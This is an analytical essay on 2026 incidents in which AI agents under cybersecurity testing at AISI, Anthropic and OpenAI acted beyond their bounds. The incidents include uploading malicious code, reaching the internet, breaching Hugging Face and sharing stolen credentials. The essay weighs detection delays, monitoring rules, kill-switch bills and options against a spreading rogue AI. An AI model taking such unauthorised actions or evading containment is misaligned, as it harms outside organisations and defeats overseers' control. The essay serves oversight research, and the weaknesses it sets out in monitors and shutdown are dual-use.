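AISI's agents began acting out of bounds on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, security monitoring detected data leaving a test system in an unusual way, and the team running the test began reviewing the agents' activity within minutes. They found that one agent had submitted malicious code to a real software project. AISI's *Incident Report* says that staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

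AISI had run the test 122 times with seven models. It found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It knows of no resulting harm, partly because a human maintainer of the software project rejected the malicious code. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) dates AISI's public report to 4 August, a week after the alert.

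An hour is quick, but the agents had been acting out of bounds for up to three days before anyone noticed. AISI acknowledges that it had no system for watching this test as it ran, and that general security monitoring caught the problem after the fact. Ending the runs also left behind accounts and files that agents had created on the software-sharing site GitHub. Later agents found and reused them, and AISI had to work with GitHub to remove them.

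OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its records of past hacking tests, starting on 23 July. That day it found signs that Claude might have reached the internet and stopped all such tests. By the next day it had identified three incidents. On 27 July it told the two affected organisations it could reach, and on 30 July it published its findings.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest incidents to April, so the longest detection delay was between 12 and 16 weeks, depending on the day in April. Neither of the organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed anything. Anthropic could look back that far because it still had the records.

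The incidents involved six runs out of 141,006. Before July, Anthropic had mostly checked a sample of run records after the tests were over, which made rare events easy to miss. A random 1% sample of the runs would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six, and a 10% sample would have had a 47% chance. Anthropic has not said how large its samples were.

| Case | Detection delay | Recognition delay | Stopping the agents |
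|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 14 days | About 55 days | 5.5 hours from the July alert to the first stops, 10 days to the last |
| AISI | Up to about 3 days | Less than an hour | Within an hour of the alert |
| Anthropic | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest incident | About a day | Nobody needed to, as the runs had ended |

OpenAI's detection delay happens to match the 14-day median that Mandiant reported for ordinary intrusions in 2025. Several differences between the cases could explain why its recognition delay was much longer than AISI's. AISI had 122 runs to check, and the people who ran the test reviewed it themselves. AISI's alert also came a week after OpenAI's announcement, so its staff had a precedent for an agent attacking a real target, which OpenAI's staff did not have in May.

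Nobody at Anthropic stopped an attack while it was under way. One of its models stopped on its own after concluding that its target was real. In another incident, a public website's security systems automatically removed malicious software that Claude had uploaded, but only after it had been available for about an hour and 15 real computers had run it.

### OpenAI's new rules for stopping its agents

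OpenAI's new rules, published on 26 August, require chain-of-thought monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. When a monitor finds something worrying, the system should notify staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the staff paged cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

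A pause could therefore come as much as an hour after the monitor first finds a problem. On 19 July, the pause would have come by about 13:00 UTC, four and a half hours before responders began stopping the tests. Most of the serious steps that OpenAI lists for that day came after 14:40.

A pause after an hour would have prevented most of the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted days, but not all of it. On 11 July, agents shared the first credentials they took from its systems 26 minutes after obtaining them. Within hours, hundreds of agents were getting in the same way.

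The main change is that staff who are unsure should now stop the test by default, whereas in June they apparently needed a reason to stop it. This may not be enough by itself, because staff could still mark an alarm as false if they trusted an explanation like the one the responders had on 27 June. In a related problem with Anthropic's training, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed tasks as false alarms.

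OpenAI also plans to rely less on people. As of August it was working on ending tests automatically if nobody answers a page, and on tools to halt every test of a given kind at once. Its stated end goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". By the end of that month Anthropic was already using a narrower form of automatic shutdown in its own hacking tests. When its monitor detects an agent trying to escape a test or unexpectedly reaching the internet, it blocks the action, ends the task and then alerts a person.

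### Whether the new monitoring would have worked

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If that estimate is right and staff had followed the new rule, they would have paused the tests about 23 hours before the breach.

The estimate comes from running the new monitors on records of the old incident, and OpenAI says it had used lessons from that incident to improve the monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour. Such a test shows that the monitors can recognise an attack their designers have already studied, but it is much weaker evidence of how they would handle a different one. OpenAI says that future incidents may not resemble this one.

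False alarms are another difficulty. Suppose OpenAI monitors a million runs, ten of them dangerous, and its monitor catches all ten but also flags one in every thousand harmless runs. Staff would receive about 1,010 alarms, about 1,000 of them false. Checking each for half an hour would take about 500 hours, and people who have just dismissed a hundred false alarms may check the next one less carefully. OpenAI did not give a false-alarm rate with its estimate, so outsiders can't tell how realistic this example is.

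A retrospective test also measures only when an alert would have gone out. In June an alert did go out, two weeks before the breach, and the staff who investigated it let the test continue. A live drill would be better evidence, especially if neither the monitors' designers nor the staff on call knew what the agents would do or when. It would measure both whether an alert went out and how long people took to pause the tests. OpenAI says it is adding automated checks that regularly test whether its controls work, but as of August it had published no results.

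## What the timelines imply for the claim that a dangerous AI can be switched off

The claim that a dangerous AI can be switched off depends on six premises, which cover more than alerts and how quickly staff respond to them. At least one incident casts doubt on each premise.

| Premise | The case that bears on it most |
|---|---|
| Someone notices in time | Stuxnet's 2009 version ran for 359 days before anyone reported it |
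| People understand what is happening | The Saudi refinery's shutdowns went unexplained for 63 to 88 days |
| They can reach every running copy | OpenAI found one more version of its model ten days after it began stopping tests |
| Someone has the authority to act and will bear the cost | Jaguar Land Rover's factories stood idle for 37 days after it shut down its systems |
| The mechanism works | Triton's makers got into the refinery's own shutdown system |
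| The system stays off | OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight |

If one premise fails, the shutdown may fail too. Suppose each of the six premises has a 90% chance of holding. If they are independent, the chance that all six hold is 53%. They probably aren't independent, because an organisation that keeps good records is better both at noticing trouble and at finding every copy. That raises the combined chance, though never above 90%. The 90% figure is invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real chances.

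An automatic shutdown mechanism can remove the need for people to notice a problem, understand it and decide to act, as the Saudi refinery's safety system did. But it cannot ensure that people leave the AI off.

### The timing condition

The premises also have to hold quickly enough:

D + R + C + A < H

D is the detection delay, R is the recognition delay, C is the time people take to decide, and A is the time it takes to carry out the shutdown. H is the time from the start of the dangerous activity to serious harm. The sum of C and A is elsewhere called the containment time.

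OpenAI's case shows how the condition works, if the break-in at Hugging Face counts as the harm. The agents exchanged their first message on 12 May and entered Hugging Face on 11 July, so H was 60 days. Staff saw some of the activity after about 14 days, which left 46 days for everything else, but recognition alone took about 55 days. The first tests stopped five and a half hours after the alert of 19 July, a tiny part of the total. Connecting the June alert with what staff had seen in May would have helped OpenAI far more than a faster way to stop tests.

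At Maersk, by contrast, people noticed NotPetya quickly, but H was about seven minutes and disconnecting the network took more than two hours. Even with an instant diagnosis, they could not have disconnected it in time.

Nobody has measured H for a dangerous AI system. It could be minutes for an attack that spreads by itself, or years if the harm comes from gradually handing over important decisions. Potential victims can lengthen H by dividing up their networks or keeping manual controls.

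### A model switched off by government order

In June 2026 the US government unintentionally tested several of the premises. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order to stop any foreign national from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order also covered the company's own foreign employees, and Anthropic had to disable the models for every customer to be sure of complying. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported by 10:36 p.m. that Anthropic had done so, which means the switch-off took at most five and a quarter hours.

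The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic said Fable 5 would return the next day, as DW reported. The model was unavailable for about 19 days.

This is good evidence that a developer can quickly withdraw a model that it runs on its own systems, even one deployed, in Anthropic's words, to "hundreds of millions of people". It doesn't show whether anyone would notice or understand a danger. The government was reacting to a method of getting around Fable's safeguards, and nobody had accused the models of acting on their own. Cutting off customers is also easier than stopping every copy inside a company, which took OpenAI ten days in July.

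The order also showed how contentious the authority to switch off a model can be. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that the government has not published the order. Anthropic agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some observers suspected the administration of punishing a company it was already in dispute with. Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous its models were. Anthropic still obeyed within hours. Next time, a company that distrusts the government's motives might go to court before complying, which would lengthen C.

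Two members of the US House proposed clearer powers on 23 July, when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most advanced models. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to use it, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Ted Lieu, 2026).

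The bill's triggers include at least ten deaths, economic damage of at least $100 million, and a model's attempt to hide what it can do. A shutdown triggered by deaths or damage would come after serious harm had begun and could only limit further harm. The other triggers could allow an earlier shutdown if somebody noticed them.

Tom's Hardware adds that developers would have 15 days to report an incident. That is much longer than the whole attack on Hugging Face lasted, although they could report sooner.

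Under the bill, a company that defies a shutdown order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year. The bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model whose training used more than $100 million worth of computing. For a model earning $500 million a year, the maximum penalty is about 15 times its daily revenue. But a company earning more than $7.3 billion a year from the model would lose more revenue by obeying than it would pay in penalties for refusing. It would still have other reasons to obey, such as its reputation and its customers' safety.

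Computer Weekly reports that British MPs have backed an amendment that would let ministers close data centres if an AI system threatened a large-scale emergency. Lord Clement-Jones proposed similar powers in the House of Lords. Critics quoted in ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reply that Britain also needs to rely less on foreign technology. Their objection matters for a shutdown because a British minister could not close a data centre in Virginia.

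### How AI systems differ from worms

Most of the incidents with well-measured times involve worms or human intruders. AI systems differ from worms in ways that could make them easier or harder to stop.

A worm can run on almost any vulnerable computer, while a large AI model needs specialised chips that few organisations own in quantity. The model's files can also take up hundreds of gigabytes. Copying 400 gigabytes over a 100-megabit connection takes about nine hours, whereas NotPetya doubled its reach inside Merck roughly every seven seconds. File size is less of an obstacle between data centres, where links are much faster.

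Large models also usually run in data centres that their developers own or rent. When OpenAI, AISI and Anthropic stopped their tests in July, they could act on machines they controlled. No single organisation could have stopped WannaCry this way, because it was running on hundreds of thousands of other people's computers.

The developers also had records, which let Anthropic identify its three incidents within about a day of starting to search. Symantec, by contrast, had to reconstruct Stuxnet's spread from copies that other people happened to find. But records help only if someone reads them and makes the connection, which OpenAI's staff were slow to do.

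These advantages rest on fairly good evidence, but only for models that developers run themselves. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with enough suitable hardware can then run a copy, which the developer can neither see nor stop. Even a model that stays with its developer may have no single off switch, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* notes, because powerful systems run on many machines.

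In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organisation, proposed AI chips that would run only with a valid authorisation. Withholding authorisation could stop copies of an AI that its developer no longer controls. This would work only if countries with access to such chips agreed to build the mechanism into all of them, and the center thinks that today's versions of the mechanism need strengthening.

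The main reason to expect AI systems to be harder to stop is that they can adapt. WannaCry ran the same instructions everywhere, so one web address halted most copies. OpenAI's agents found new routes after staff had fixed the known faults. This is evidence of adaptation, but it comes only from hacking tests. The incidents don't show how much adaptation would affect a well-planned shutdown.

Society may also come to depend on AI systems too heavily to turn them off. The evidence is indirect. Maersk and Jaguar Land Rover show how costly it is to lose ordinary computers, but no comparable case shows what happens when a country loses its AI systems. In June, Anthropic's customers could still use its older models. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) notes that AI agents might replace people in some roles. If they replaced engineers at a power company, the company might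 no longer have people who could restore electricity by hand, as engineers in Ukraine did in 2015.

### What remains if an AI has already spread

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, examines what the United States could do if it missed its chance to act early. He assumes that an AI system has spread around the world or is likely to, and that officials have concluded that it poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. He then assesses three measures the US might be able to take quickly and alone.

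| Measure | What would have to be true | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions high above the ground | The pulses disable enough equipment, and harm the AI more than they harm people's ability to respond | Severe damage to power and communications, and a risk that other nuclear powers retaliate |
| Shutting down the global internet | The US gains control of many organisations at once, some of them abroad, and the AI cannot use the connections that remain | Disruption to finance, public safety and other essential services |
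| Specialised AI tools that compete with the rogue system or remove it | The tools are strong enough to win but stay under human control | They are speculative and could become a threat themselves |

Vermeer doubts that any of these would be reliable. Nobody could know how well the pulses would work without setting them off. The internet has so many redundant connections that a complete shutdown is probably infeasible. A partial shutdown might contain the AI but would not remove it, and people would have to remove it without the internet. Vermeer considers the AI tools more promising than the other options, but they do not yet exist in the form he describes.

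He concludes that existing technical measures may not work, that governments should plan together before a crisis, and that preventing one is extremely important.

Critics could reply that Vermeer has chosen the hardest version of the problem. He deliberately leaves out local measures, such as isolating a network or cutting the power to a data centre, though he says they are probably essential to any overall strategy. He expects them to be better than nuclear explosions where officials can identify specific targets. His paper therefore shows that people would have few good options if they waited until a dangerous AI system was everywhere, but not that they could not switch one off.

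If an AI system becomes much harder to stop once it has spread beyond its developer's computers, H should measure the time until it spreads, since that is the practical deadline and may come well before anyone is hurt. People would then have to recognise the danger before it had any visible effects. Past incidents give little reason for confidence that they would, since staff at the Saudi refinery misread even a complete shutdown.

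### Automatic breakers and planned escalation

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), Ross Gruetzemacher, a researcher at Wichita State University, sets out what a response plan might contain. The plan covers only cases in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The 2026 incidents don't seem to meet these criteria, since OpenAI shut down every version of its model without outside help.

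He recommends different responses to accidents and adversaries. An accident might involve many AI systems reacting to one another faster than people can supervise them. He wants accidents handled by circuit breakers, which act automatically and are easy to reset. Stock exchanges already halt trading this way when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when readings leave the safe range.

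Gruetzemacher recommends a planned series of increasingly drastic steps against an adversary, meaning an AI system that intentionally undermines human control. Each step would need approval from more senior officials than the last. The mildest affect no more than one data centre. The next may close networks or groups of data centres, and the most extreme would shut down power and other essential infrastructure, possibly harming billions of people. Officials would keep each step in place until they had verified that the threat was gone.

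He also distinguishes containing an AI system from removing the threat it poses. If containment is lifted too early, the threat returns. Something similar happened at the Saudi refinery in 2017 and at OpenAI in July 2026, when staff restarted operations without having dealt with the cause.

Gruetzemacher suggests that officials should take drastic measures when the incident's damage roughly equals the damage the measures would do. This could mean waiting too long. Suppose a shutdown would cost $10 billion, and an incident has done $10 million of damage, with the total doubling every day. The damage would reach $10 billion after about ten days, and one more day of delay would add another $10 billion.

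A better rule would look ahead. Officials should shut a system down when

pL > C

where p is the probability that the alarm is genuine, L is the loss the shutdown would prevent, and C now stands for the cost of the shutdown. If a shutdown costs $10 billion and could prevent a loss of $1 trillion, it is worth doing when p is above 1%. If it could prevent only $20 billion, p has to be above 50%. The hard part, as at Jaguar Land Rover, is estimating p and L early in a crisis.

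The rule also supports Gruetzemacher's argument for resilience. He wants governments to secure food, medicine and power supplies so that a shutdown does less harm, which would make leaders more willing to order one. Securing these supplies lowers C in the formula, as manual operation did for Ukraine's power companies in 2015, so a weaker alarm would justify acting.

The plan's main weakness is that it leaves out detection, verification and international coordination, as Gruetzemacher acknowledges. In many of the measured cases, noticing and understanding the attack took far longer than stopping it. He argues that a response should still function when detection and verification work poorly, and the refinery's automatic shutdown supports this argument.

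But under the plan, officials must choose between a breaker that they can reset quickly and measures that they must keep in place, so they need to know whether they face an accident or an adversary. Staff at the refinery and at the smaller Polish heating plant mistook attacks for ordinary faults. Gruetzemacher wants very high confidence in the diagnosis before officials take the most extreme measures, but concedes that such confidence may be unlikely to come quickly.

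### Whether AI attacks are fast or harmful enough to justify the worry

Marcus Hutchins, who halted WannaCry, thinks security companies exaggerate how much AI has changed cyberattacks. In MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie*, published in September 2026, he argues that automated attacks are decades old and that worms were much faster than language models. He says "machine speed" now refers to a small group of attacks in which human intruders used to move through a network by hand, and he sees little evidence that AI is widely used even in those.

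Hutchins accepts that attackers are getting faster. According to figures he cites from the security company CrowdStrike, intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes after their first foothold to reach another machine or gain greater privileges. The fastest took 27 seconds. These times were already falling before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

Hutchins blames much of the delay on how organisations make decisions. Software may raise an alert within seconds, but it can then take days for analysts to check it, managers to discuss it and another team to carry out the fix. If the fix takes 30 minutes and the intruder needs 29, even an instant diagnosis comes too late. He therefore wants companies to isolate a suspicious computer automatically and investigate afterwards, because they can always reconnect it.

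On balance, this supports the timing condition. An attack does not have to be as fast as Slammer to outpace an organisation that needs days to decide. Hutchins is right that such attacks are rare so far, but part of his case relies on a test of an older model, Mythos Preview. That model took over a simulated, undefended network in three of ten attempts. By July, agents running newer models were breaking into real organisations.

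His remedy also works best when a shutdown causes little disruption, as when an employee goes without a laptop for an hour. A hospital or a pipeline is harder to reconnect, as Colonial found.

Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, makes a different case for calm in *Control. Ownership. Perspective* (August 2026). He judges the real harm from the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI negligible and "arguably" zero, and thinks the conditions of their tests are unlikely to occur in the real world yet. He was more worried by a suspected Iranian intrusion into water systems in Minnesota, which had nothing to do with AI and received much less attention.

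Martin nonetheless criticises the tests severely, writing that nobody was watching the agents in real time and that it is unclear whether anyone watching could have stopped them. He says nobody should test such agents without both monitoring them and being able to stop them. He praises AISI for promising to do both, but notes that its incident would not have happened if it had made the change straight after OpenAI's disclosure.

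He also argues that every AI agent should have an owner who answers for what it does. Governments held North Korea responsible for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya, although neither country seems to have intended all of the damage. A clear owner could speed up the decision to shut an agent down, because everyone would know whose job it was. But accountability doesn't help anyone find a running system whose owner is unknown, a problem Hugging Face faced for several days.

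Martin's point about harm has little bearing on the delays. OpenAI would have taken just as long to understand what its agents were doing if they had been doing something worse. Some of the good outcomes also depended on other people, such as the maintainer who rejected the code from AISI's agent. Martin's point is more useful for deciding how much to worry about these incidents than for judging whether people could stop a more dangerous one in time.

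### RAND's exercise and the need to know the attacker

A 2025 RAND exercise shows why identifying an attacker can matter before anyone switches anything off. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the exercise over two months, starting that spring. Participants played the cabinet-level officials who advise the US president on national security. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The last group consisted entirely of officials, while the one before it had one official among twelve participants.

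Each run lasted two hours and had two stages. In the first, a cyberattack had struck vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. Participants had to decide how to respond, including whether to consider military action and whether to shut down digital systems to contain the damage. In the second, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world for unknown reasons.

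Participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to deter or pre-empt further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If an AI system was acting alone, they needed China's help immediately to close off networks and stop the system spreading. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation.

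The exercise does not measure how well any response would work. Its scenario was also designed to make attribution important, since participants did not know the culprit at first and then learned it was an unusual one. The exercise is still useful evidence of how people with relevant experience reason about such a crisis and what they find they don't know.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a later series of sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. The scenario posed a different problem, in which criminals use a fictional AI model called FlowGPT for cyberattacks. The government backs the model, so it could presumably order a shutdown easily but would also bear much of the cost.

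Participants in the American exercise got their answer after a week. In the real cases, a first technical clue sometimes emerged within a week, but allied governments usually took between 75 and 1,520 days to issue formal statements.

A president would not need all the detail in those statements. Experts disagreed for months about which Russian service had attacked Poland, but Russia was responsible under either answer. The harder problem in RAND's scenario is telling whether the attacker is a state or an AI system that nobody is directing. Hugging Face could say within five days that an AI system had attacked it, but not whose system it was or whether anyone had ordered the attack.

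Early accusations may also be least reliable when the culprit is new. Ukraine quickly and correctly accused Russia. But in RAND's scenario, American officials who suspected their most obvious rival would probably have blamed China, and might have started a confrontation with the country whose help they needed most.

Smith and colleagues report that participants looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defences of essential infrastructure, isolating data centres that attackers might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Officials could begin all of these in the first hour, without waiting to learn who was responsible.

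But participants in every run doubted that the US could carry out a large shutdown of machines and infrastructure. They did not know which systems were most at risk or which to unplug first. Private companies own many of these systems, and some of the manufacturers are abroad, so the government would need their cooperation at short notice. Participants wanted the government to work out these priorities and arrange the cooperation before a crisis.
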